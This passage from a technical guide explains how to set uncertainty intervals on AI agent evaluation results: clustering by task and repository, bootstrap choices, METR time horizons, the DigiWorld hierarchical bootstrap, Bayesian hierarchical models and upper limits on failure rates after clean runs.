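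Treating tasks as independent instead of grouping them by repository can change a conclusion. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a coding agent's software. With limited working memory for the model, the new configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and from 31 to 72 on 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Both gains were highly significant when Lewis treated tasks as independent. Only the Pro gain remained significant in a repository-level test that corrected for six comparisons.

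The Verified gain may still be real. The repository test counts only how many repositories improved and how many got worse, ignoring the size of each change, so it has little power when there are few repositories. It also gives every repository equal weight. The result does show that 169 tasks are weaker evidence about new repositories than about new tasks from the same repositories.

Nguyen measured how much adding many tasks but few repositories helps an evaluation detect improvements. One panel had 72 tasks from 18 repositories, and a larger one had 200 tasks from 20. In simulations of a rule that clusters by repository, the chance of confirming an improvement of about 5 points, spread evenly across repositories, rose from roughly 60% with the smaller panel to 90% with the larger one. When the improvement was confined to four repositories, the chance rose only from 16% to 25%.

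## Bootstrap intervals and their limits

The clustered formula gives the standard error of a mean. Other results, such as a median or a value read off a fitted curve, may have no simple formula for their standard error, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap. They resample the data with replacement many times, as if the sample were the population, recalculate the result each time, and use the spread of those results as the error bar. Evaluators still have to decide what to resample, and the error bar covers only the sources of variation they include.

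### Four ways to redraw the data

The overall procedure is always the same:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    redraw the data in one of the ways below
    save the mean of the redrawn scores
standard_error = standard deviation of the saved means
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved means
```

The last line gives a percentile interval. For the invented data, with 40 tasks and ten runs each, the options are:

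| What to redraw | One redraw | Claim it matches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from the pool | Draw 400 runs from all 400, ignoring tasks | None here (it assumes a new task for every run) | 1.36 points |
| Runs within fixed tasks | Keep all 40 tasks and draw ten runs from each task's own ten | A rerun of the same tasks | 0.94 points |
| Whole tasks | Draw 40 tasks from the 40 and keep all ten runs of each | New tasks | 3.11 points |
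| Every level | Draw 40 tasks, then ten runs from each drawn task's ten | New tasks, with some variance counted twice | 3.24 points |

These are the values that an unlimited number of redraws would give. The formulas in earlier sections gave 0.99 points for a rerun and 3.15 for new tasks, so the bootstrap is close but not exact.

Resampling whole tasks gives a percentile interval of about 2.8% to 14.8%, compared with 1.8% to 14.2% for the interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. The percentile interval extends further upward because a redraw can include task 40, which always fails, three or four times, but can't include it fewer than zero times. The percentile interval also can't go below 0%.

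### Too few clusters

A bootstrap over G clusters understates the variance by a factor of (G − 1)/G, for the following reason:

1. Let V be the true variance of the cluster averages. The mean of G independent clusters then has variance V/G.
2. The bootstrap draws from the G observed averages. The variance of a single draw is the sum of their squared distances from their own mean, divided by G.
3. That sum is (G − 1)V on average, not GV. The clustered formula corrects for this by multiplying by G/(G − 1), but the bootstrap doesn't.
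4. The bootstrap variance of the mean is therefore (G − 1)/G × V/G on average.

Percentile intervals have a further problem. They extend roughly 1.96 bootstrap standard errors to each side, which would be right if the standard error were known exactly. With ten clusters it is itself a rough estimate, and the correct multiplier is 2.26. For cluster averages that follow a bell curve, the two problems together have these effects:

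| Clusters | Standard error too small by | Percentile interval too narrow by | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 4% | About 94% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | About 90% |
| 5 | 11% | 37% | Under 85% |

Failure rates are usually skewed, which tends to lower the coverage further. (The next section covers remedies.)

The error is negligible for forty independent tasks but not for ten families. Redrawing the ten invented families gives a standard error of 4.9 points instead of 5.2, and a percentile interval from 0% to about 19%. The true failure rate cannot be 0%, because the agent has already failed 32 times. The interval's lower end is 0% because seven of the ten families had no failures, and 2.8% of redraws consist entirely of those seven.

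The same shortfall occurs at every level where the bootstrap redraws a small group. If the families are fixed and the evaluators redraw the four tasks within each, the standard error is 1.9 points instead of 2.2. Redrawing the T runs within a task multiplies the estimated within-task variance by (T − 1)/T, so with three runs per task, the standard error for a rerun is 18% too small. With one run per task, it is zero because every draw returns the same run.

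### Counting run noise twice

Redrawing every level looks more thorough than redrawing whole tasks, but it counts most of the within-task variance twice. If n is large enough to ignore the factor (n − 1)/n, the variance builds up like this:

1. Redrawing whole tasks gives B/n + W/(nT). The second term is already there because each task's observed failure rate includes the luck of its T runs.
2. Redrawing the runs within each drawn task adds that luck again. Because of the (T − 1)/T shortfall, it adds (1 − 1/T) × W/(nT) on average.
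3. The total is B/n + (2 − 1/T) × W/(nT).

With ten runs per task, the bootstrap counts the within-task variance 1.9 times. The standard error for the invented data is still only 4% too large, because most of the variance lies between tasks. It would be about 10% too large on the 32 coding tasks that Podivilov and colleagues ran five times each, where the ICC was 0.37. With an ICC of 0.1 and five runs per task, it would be 23% too large. With ten runs per task and all tasks equally hard, it would be 38% too large.

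Redrawing only the highest level that the evaluators sampled, and keeping everything below it intact, avoids this double counting. In the invented data, redrawing families, then tasks, then runs gives a standard error of 5.4 points. Redrawing families alone gives 4.9, and the clustered formula gives 5.2. The first figure is above 5.2 because double counting raises the estimate by more than having only ten families lowers it, but it would be unwise to rely on such errors cancelling.

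### No failures, or only one failing task

A bootstrap can resample only outcomes that occurred. If an agent never fails during an evaluation, every resample has a failure rate of zero and the interval has zero width, whichever level the evaluators resample. They then need a different method to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

The interval is also unreliable when failures are confined to one task. If only task 40 had failures, the failure rate would be 2.5%, and 36% of redraws would leave that task out. The percentile interval would run from 0% to 7.5%, and would depend entirely on how often task 40 was drawn.

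### Crossed designs

When forty tasks share the same five mailboxes, tasks and mailboxes are crossed, and no way of resampling the data is exactly right. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the invented agent's failure rate is 12% under half of all mailbox seeds and 4% under the rest. The true standard error for new tasks and new seeds is 3.6 points. Resampling only tasks gives about 3.1 points, because every resample contains the same five seeds. Resampling only seeds gives about 1.8 points.

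Owen's 2007 "pigeonhole bootstrap" redraws tasks and seeds independently and uses the outcome for each resulting task-seed pair. In this example it gives about 3.7 points. This is slightly too large because the method counts noise specific to one task-seed pair about three times, since that noise also affects the task averages and the seed averages. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to err towards intervals that are too wide, and the error is small when tasks and seeds account for most of the variance.

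### DigiWorld's hierarchical bootstrap

DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues' benchmark of 15 Android apps, has both nested and crossed levels. Each app has its own scenarios, and each scenario's configurations cross task details, data, themes and starting screens.

The suite score is the average of the 15 app success rates, so each app counts equally, however many scenarios it has. To calculate the interval, the researchers resample the scenarios within each app, then the values on each axis of variation independently, then the runs within each configuration. They repeat this 1,000 times and take percentiles of the resulting scores. They never resample the apps, which they describe as a curated population, not a random sample.

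The method was tested on simulated evaluations, each with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario (three values on each of three axes) and three runs per configuration. The settings were based on real DigiWorld results. App success rates ranged from 16% to 62%, and the standard deviation was 25 percentage points between scenarios in an app and 5 points between configurations of a scenario. The experiment was repeated 200 times to count how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true suite score.

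| Levels redrawn | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

This is strong evidence against redrawing only runs when the claim concerns new scenarios. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that each level captures genuine uncertainty, but that is doubtful for configurations. If configurations vary independently, the simulation's settings imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for new configurations of the same scenarios, compared with 2.3 points for new scenarios. Intervals based on the smaller error would contain the true score less than 30% of the time, not 56%. The rest of the rise in coverage probably comes from counting run noise repeatedly, because redrawing three crossed axes with three values each counts the noise in a configuration's average about 3.6 times.

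A second simulation in the paper, in which runs were the only source of noise because scenarios and configurations within an app did not differ, shows the same problem more clearly. Intervals from redrawing runs alone were 1.3 points wide and had 86% coverage. Most of that shortfall comes from having only three runs per configuration, and correcting for it would require a width of about 1.6 points. Redrawing the full hierarchy gave intervals 6.1 points wide, all of which contained the true score. With modest differences added (8 points between scenarios and 3 between configurations), coverage fell to 60% for runs alone and stayed at 100% for the full hierarchy. Redrawing the full hierarchy is therefore about right when scenarios differ as much as DigiWorld's do, but far too cautious when they hardly differ.

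For a single configuration, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval, which keeps a sensible width when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%. After no successes in three runs, it extends from 0% to 56%. In their simulation with three runs, the usual formula's interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%. The 25% figure depends partly on how they simulated the roughly 68% of real configurations that had no successes. They gave each of these a random true success rate, averaging 12.5% for three failed runs. If many of those configurations are impossible for the agent, the usual formula's zero-width interval at 0% would be correct for them.

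Holding the apps fixed means the suite interval covers new scenarios in these 15 apps but not new apps. This interval suits comparisons of agents on DigiWorld, but it is too narrow for estimating how an agent would handle other apps. If the simulated app rates were evenly spread between 16% and 62%, including the variation between apps would raise the standard error from 2.3 points to about 4.4.

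On the real benchmark, the suite intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped widely, and GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. The researchers also estimated the expected loss from acting on overconfident intervals for each app. For each app where a method showed a significant difference between Claude and Gemini, they multiplied the chance of picking the worse model by the true gap, then added up the results. The total was 9.8% with the usual formula and 6.0% with the hierarchical bootstrap, under which three more apps showed no significant difference.

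### METR's time-horizon intervals

The best-known bootstrap intervals for AI agents are probably those that METR, a research non-profit, reports for its 50% time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of the agent's success rate against task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

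There is no simple formula for the standard error of that crossing point. METR resamples about 80 task families, then the tasks within each sampled family, then the attempts at each task. Tasks in large families get less weight, and METR recalculates the weights and refits the curve for each resample. The interval is meant to reflect how the result would vary with a new set of families, which is sensible for a claim about general ability.

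Resampling all three levels counts some variance more than once, but probably not much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the variance at that length is therefore between tasks.

The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

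| Agent | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The intervals widen as fewer tasks remain that agents can't do. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width for Opus 4.6 to a nearly saturated benchmark. The suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. Some bootstrap resamples include few of the long tasks that the agent fails, so the fitted curve crosses 50% success at a task length far beyond any in the suite. The interval's upper end, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task.

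Adding long tasks brings the upper end of the interval closer to the estimate. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number of long ones, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

### What METR's intervals leave out

The bootstrap treats each task's length as known. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For tasks without a human time, researchers estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of 4. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times.

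ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the analysis, which widened the intervals by 14%. Bias matters more than this random noise. An error shared by all the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

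Bootstrap intervals also don't reveal errors in the model fitted to the data, because every redraw repeats them. In March 2026, METR corrected such an error by removing a penalty in its software that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%.

In the same analysis, METR tried other reasonable choices. Fitting other curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent agents by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed four times out of five, by up to 100%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12.0 hours to 7.2, mostly because it did very well on a few public research tasks. METR also changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This improved the record of Opus 4.6 but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because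 the fitted curve was steeper without those failures.

METR notes that such choices generally leave the estimates inside the intervals, and considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the changes lower the 50% horizon, which suggests that the interval should be lower, not just wider. Combined changes can also bring the estimate down to the interval's lower end. When METR uses only private tasks, corrects for noisy task lengths and fits a curve that allows for occasional slips on easy tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours. METR warns against relying on such numbers because the correction for noise is very uncertain.

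Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine the shape of the curve. They call the assumption that all runs are independent "certainly wrong", although the fitted success rates may still be right. Their preferred model includes effects for task families and correlation between runs of the same task. It also drops METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a small gain in ability can greatly lengthen an agent's horizon within that range. METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks but fits the same shape each time, so its intervals don't include uncertainty about the shape.

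Intervals that allow for new tasks are also the wrong way to check whether a change in software affected the results. When METR moved to the Inspect framework, all the new time horizons fell within the old intervals. METR acknowledges that this is a weak test, because the intervals allow for new task families and tasks, and so overstate how much results should vary when the same tasks are rerun. A task-by-task comparison of scores found that two of the five models tested, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old software.

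### Are the intervals too wide to be useful?

Critics of METR's chart argue that the intervals are too wide to distinguish agents that clearly differ in ability. Researchers at METR agree that the intervals are wide, but reply that much of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model, so the differences between models are generally significant.

A bootstrap sample with many hard tasks lowers every agent's time horizon, so two agents' intervals can overlap even when one agent is reliably ahead. But METR runs the bootstrap separately for each agent, so readers can't tell from the published intervals how much of the error is shared. To find out, evaluators would have to use the same resampled tasks for both agents and calculate the ratio of their horizons for each sample.

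The change of task suite in January 2026 suggests that a good part of the error is not shared between models. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell from 2.1 to 1.5. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

Shared error also doesn't help someone who needs the horizon itself. A safety policy might treat an agent that can do 5 hours of work quite differently from one that can do 66. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to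 AI research were also getting harder to measure.

These problems affect the estimated rate of progress less than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the estimate does depend on the task suite. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old suite (interval 129 to 211) and 131 days with the new one (107 to 161).

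## Intervals when there are few tasks

For new templates, the ten invented families give a clustered standard error of 5.2 points. The t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26 for ten clusters, so the 95% interval runs from about −4% to 20%. This interval is wider than the one based on 1.96, as it should be, but its negative lower end suggests that the method's assumptions fit these data badly.

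### Why the normal approximation fails

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side relies on the assumptions that the estimate follows a bell curve over repeated samples and that the calculated standard error is close to the true one. Both assumptions are often false when a failure rate is estimated from a few clusters.

Suppose the agent fails 80% of the time on one template in ten and never fails on the others, so the true failure rate is 8%. A random sample of ten templates has a 35% chance of including none on which the agent fails. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so coverage is about 65%. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26 doesn't improve coverage, because the standard error in those samples is zero. With forty templates, the chance of such a sample falls to 1.5%.

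Unlimited runs of each invented task would reduce the standard error for new templates only from 5.2 to 5.1 points, and the estimate would still come from just ten families.

Coverage falls further when clusters differ in size, because a few large clusters then dominate the estimate. In 2008, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller simulated data with ten clusters and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 87% to 88% of the time when the clusters were the same size, but 82% of the time when half of them were five times as large as the rest. In the earlier example, where the evaluators ran task 40 fifty times and each of the other 39 tasks ten times, the effective number of clusters is about six by a common measure.

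There is no safe minimum number of clusters. MacKinnon says we can't know when there are enough, because other features of the sample can matter greatly. Cameron and Miller (2022), in slides for a survey of cluster-robust inference, add that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters.

### Corrections to the clustered standard error

The 5.2 points already include the factor G/(G − 1), which corrects a downward bias in the variance (G is the number of clusters).

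With G clusters, the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom allows for error in the estimated standard error. Its 95% multiplier is 2.02 for forty clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five. The resulting interval is exact if the cluster averages are normally distributed with equal variance, but it doesn't correct for skewness.

Bias-reduced variance estimators correct for unequal clusters. A large cluster pulls the mean towards itself, which makes its residuals too small. The CR2 estimator divides each cluster's squared sum of residuals by one minus the cluster's share of the data. CR3, which is more conservative, is equivalent to leaving out one cluster at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes. For a plain average over equal clusters, both give the same result as the factor G/(G − 1), so they make no difference for the ten families. In the example with fifty runs of task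 40, CR2 raises the standard error of the mean over runs from 9.9 points to 10.4, and CR3 raises it to 10.9.

The 2008 simulations also show how much CR3 helps with equal clusters in a regression:

| Clusters | Coverage, usual formula with multiplier 1.96 | Coverage, CR3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93% | 94% |
| 20 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 88% | 91% |
| 5 | 79% | 86% |

The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. For a failure rate it works like this:

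1. Pick a candidate for the true rate, such as 15%, and subtract it from each family's observed rate.
2. Give each family a plus or a minus sign at random, and multiply its deviation by that sign.
3. Divide the average of the new deviations by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat for many sign patterns. Keep the candidate if at least 5% of the patterns give a result as far from zero as the real data do.
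5. The interval consists of all the candidates kept.

Ten families have only 1,024 sign patterns, so we can try them all. The interval runs from 0% to 20%. It excludes negative rates because all ten deviations from a negative candidate rate are positive, which makes the observed sign pattern the most extreme one possible.

With five clusters, the smallest share the method can produce is 1 in 16, or about 6%, so it can never reject a candidate at the 5% level. For fewer than ten clusters, the usual advice is to draw from six possible multipliers instead of two signs. *Pitfalls When Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* reports that wild bootstrap methods generally do better than t-tests but can also be very misleading, particularly when only a few clusters receive the treatment.

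None of these methods can reveal a bad template that the evaluators didn't sample. If all ten families had no failures, every interval described so far would have zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding pseudo-counts (a few imaginary outcomes) to the cluster bootstrap to make it more stable when samples are small and rates are extreme.

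### Borrowing information from earlier evaluations

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the shortfall on real results by repeatedly drawing small samples from two large pools and checking how often a cluster bootstrap interval contained the score on the whole pool. One pool held maths problems generated from templates, and the other held coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

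| Sample | Clusters | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 coding tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| | 4 repositories | 82% |
| | 2 repositories | 53% |
| | 1 repository | 0% |

With a single repository, every redraw returns the same tasks, and the sample contains no information about differences between repositories. Qiu therefore estimated the intraclass correlation from other data (fifteen separate maths questions, or ten earlier submissions to the coding benchmark) and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98%, even with one repository.

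This works only if the earlier results resemble the new ones. The correlation within repositories varied about tenfold between submissions, and Qiu describes the prediction as a planning figure for a typical submission. The correction also failed when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. In that case, coverage with ten templates was 76%.

### Simulations of small benchmarks

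Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in all. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

Even with 100 independent questions, the normal interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. For smaller benchmarks in this design, exact calculation gives coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. With three questions, half of the data sets are all correct or all incorrect, so the interval has zero width. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was also well below the nominal level. The Wilson score interval and a simple Bayesian interval both did well.

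A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the questions are independent and the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, the posterior after s successes and f failures is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which most statistical software can calculate.

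For clustered questions, they gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. A number d controls how similar the clusters are. The intraclass correlation equals 1/(1 + d), so the invented data, with a correlation of 0.48, have a d of about 1.1. The prior for d has a mean of 1. In pseudocode, for failures:

```
draw 10,000 pairs (rate, d) from the priors
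for each pair:
    weight = product, over clusters, of the probability
             of that cluster's failures given rate and d
resample the pairs in proportion to their weights
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the resampled rates
```

Only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. The clustered standard error with a normal multiplier fell short on small samples.

The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same distributions that it used as priors, which guarantees that a correct Bayesian calculation has the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with true rates concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed at single values, and coverage for clustered questions stayed close to ideal. But these tests didn't change the distribution of d, which matters most when there are few clusters. Bowyer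 and colleagues also say they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data, but they didn't try the econometric corrections on it. They dismissed t intervals as too wide, but tested them only on the difference between two models.

### A hierarchical model, step by step

A model with several levels can represent tasks, families and seeds at once. Most such models work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 8% has −2.4 and 99% has 4.6. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add effects without producing a rate below 0% or above 100%.

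1. Start with an overall level, m.
2. Each family has an effect drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation.
3. Each task within a family has an effect drawn from a second normal distribution.
4. Each environment seed within a task has an effect drawn from a third.
5. The log-odds of failure for a run are m + family effect + task effect + seed effect.
6. The run fails with the corresponding probability.

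The software estimates m and the three standard deviations together with all the individual effects. A Bayesian version also needs a prior for m and for each standard deviation.

Because all tasks share a common distribution, the model pulls each task's estimate towards the average. This is called shrinkage or partial pooling. It is easiest to calculate with the beta distribution from the previous example, where the estimate for a task with T runs is:

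(failures + d × overall rate)/(T + d)

With an overall rate of 8% and a d of 1.08, ten runs per task give these estimates:

| Failures in ten runs | Observed rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |

The task's own data have a weight of T/(T + d), or 90%. With one run per task, the weight would be 48%, so the estimated failure rate would be 52% for a task that failed and 4% for one that passed.

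Converting m back into a rate gives the failure rate of the middle task, not the average rate over new tasks. Suppose there are only task effects, m is −4.9 and the standard deviation is 3, which would produce data much like the invented table. The middle task has a failure rate of 0.7%, but the average over all tasks is 8%, because a few tasks have very high rates. To get the average, we draw many new tasks from the fitted distribution, convert each one's log-odds to a rate and take the mean. Repeating this for many plausible values of m and the standard deviation gives a credible interval for the average. The rate of a single new task is far less certain, since 95% of tasks in this example have rates between almost 0% and 73%.

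### HiBayES and the NIST models

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe the UK AI Security Institute's software package for such models. They applied it to 11,650 runs of four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten runs per task in each setting. On most tasks, the language models succeeded either every time or never. A statistical model that drew each task's success rate from a beta distribution predicted the data better than one with a plain binomial distribution, and they recommend the former for agent evaluations. The language models they tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, but the same pattern appears in the 2026 results for newer agents.

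*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical (HiBayES) models with simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when they are wrong.

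In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues fitted log-odds models to results from 22 language models on three question benchmarks. Their intervals for accuracy on new questions were narrower than those from simple averages. NIST, which published the work, notes that this precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. The log-odds models also separate inconsistency in answers to the same question from differences in difficulty between questions. Average accuracy was about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Answers to the same table problem were more consistent than answers to the same logic problem, but accuracy varied more across table problems.

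### Do the priors decide the answer?

The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior is subjective, and with few tasks it may determine the result. Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticize a prior when it is stated, and that treating all success rates as equally likely is also an assumption, often a poor one. They recommend simulating data from the prior and checking whether the data look reasonable.

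Their first example gives the objection some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% in one domain, coding, and 84% in the other, reasoning. These scores are 1.8 apart in log-odds, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 between domains. But the prior gives only a 5% chance to a standard deviation above 0.2. Two domains are too little data to overcome this prior, so the most plausible value after seeing the data is only about 0.35. This barely affects the estimates for coding and reasoning, which rest on 8,025 answers, but it would make an interval for a third domain far too narrow.

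Hardy and colleagues' analysis of leaderboards contains a similar case. On GAIA, the software that turns an AI model into an agent accounted for 4% of the variance in a standard mixed model and 47% in the Bayesian version. Each leaderboard included only two or three such programs, too few to show which estimate is more accurate. On SciCode, a science coding benchmark, differences between tasks accounted for 23% or 24% of the variance, depending on the method.

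A sensitivity check repeats the analysis with other reasonable priors. The table below does this for the invented data, using the beta model from the simulations. It first treats the forty tasks as independent clusters, then the ten families. (For simplicity, the family version treats a family's 40 runs as interchangeable.)

| Prior | Forty tasks | Ten families |
|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely, d about 1 | 5% to 18% | 3% to 29% |
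| Low failure rates more likely (mean 10%), d about 1 | 4% to 16% | 2% to 21% |
| All failure rates equally likely, d about 10 (clusters more alike, as in HiBayES) | 4% to 17% | 2% to 24% |

Changing the prior moves the upper end by two percentage points with forty tasks and by eight with ten families. The result therefore depends partly on the prior, and evaluators should report the range across priors. The company's decision would be the same under every prior, because the 11% it can tolerate lies inside all six intervals. The upper ends are also higher than those of the t intervals, which are 14% for tasks and 20% for families. This is because the beta model allows for a skewed population in which a small sample may have missed some of the worst clusters, and because a prior that treats all rates as equally likely pulls the estimate up.

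Extreme results need the same caution. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) studied shopping agents that chose the target product every time in some conditions. The point estimate for those conditions depended partly on the prior, so the study based its conclusions on the end of the interval that the data determined.

Evaluators who want to avoid priors can use the wild bootstrap or t intervals, and some tools also avoid priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses frequentist methods in its small-sample software, although it acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. With ten families, though, the frequentist intervals also depend on assumptions. The t interval assumes that family averages are roughly bell-shaped, and the wild bootstrap treats deviations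 above and below the true rate as equally likely, but seven of the ten observed families have no failures.

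## Putting an upper limit on a failure rate

Suppose the developers repair the invented agent, and the evaluators run the new version 25 times on each of forty fresh tasks. It doesn't fail in any of the 1,000 runs. Every clustered standard error is then zero and every bootstrap interval has zero width, although the agent might fail on a forty-first task. The evaluators can still calculate an upper limit, the highest failure rate that would leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If they ignore clustering, their limit could be too low by a factor of 24.

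### The rule of three

For independent runs, the limit follows in four steps:

1. If the agent fails with probability p in each of N independent runs, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^N.
2. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^N = 0.05. With any higher p, a clean result would be even less likely.
3. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
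4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N.

The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) describes this kind of test as a "zero-acceptance experiment", a standard procedure for disease control in animal facilities. Researchers examine N animals and accept that the disease is rare only if none has it. Evaluators who discard the tasks an agent failed and apply the rule to the rest have not run such an experiment.

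The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/N. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* gives this two-sided version for trials in which no treatment fails. Both versions are in use, so a report should specify which one it uses. The limits below are one-sided unless marked otherwise.

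### No failures in forty tasks

| What counts as one independent observation | N | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Every 12.5 runs (the design effect for an ICC of 0.48) | 80 | 3.7% |
| Every task | 40 | 7.2% |

The last row is the safest. A task with failure probability p passes all 25 runs with probability (1 − p)^25, which is at most 1 − p. If the average failure rate over the population is μ, a randomly drawn task passes all its runs with probability at most 1 − μ, and forty independent tasks all do so with probability at most (1 − μ)^40. So the 7.2% limit holds for any ICC, as long as the tasks resemble independent random draws from the population.

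More runs per task don't lower this limit. With 25,000 runs per task, the pooled limit would fall to 0.0003%, but the limit from forty tasks would stay at 7.2%. If the forty tasks came from only ten templates, the safe limit for new templates would be 26%. The company that can tolerate an 11% failure rate could accept the agent with a limit of 7.2% but not with a limit of 26%.

### Why a clean result can't show the ICC

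To estimate the ICC, we check whether failures fall on the same tasks or on different ones. Without failures there is nothing to check, and the formulas break down. One common estimator appears in *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats*, where the clusters are farms. For n tasks with T runs each, F failures on a task and an overall failure rate r, it is:

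ICC = 1 − (sum over tasks of F(T − F)/T) / (n(T − 1) × r(1 − r))

For the original invented data, this formula gives 1 − 14.0/26.5 = 0.47, close to the earlier 0.48. With no failures, it gives zero divided by zero.

Evaluators therefore have to assume an ICC or use one from another kind of failure, usually a more common one. In medicine, rare outcomes often have much lower ICCs than common ones. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* reports an ICC of 0.165 for haemorrhagic complications of pregnancy and childbirth as a group, which affected 24.8% of the women, and an ICC of 0.005 for uterine rupture, which affected 0.3%. Postpartum haemorrhage is one exception, since it was half as common as the whole group but had a higher ICC of 0.248.

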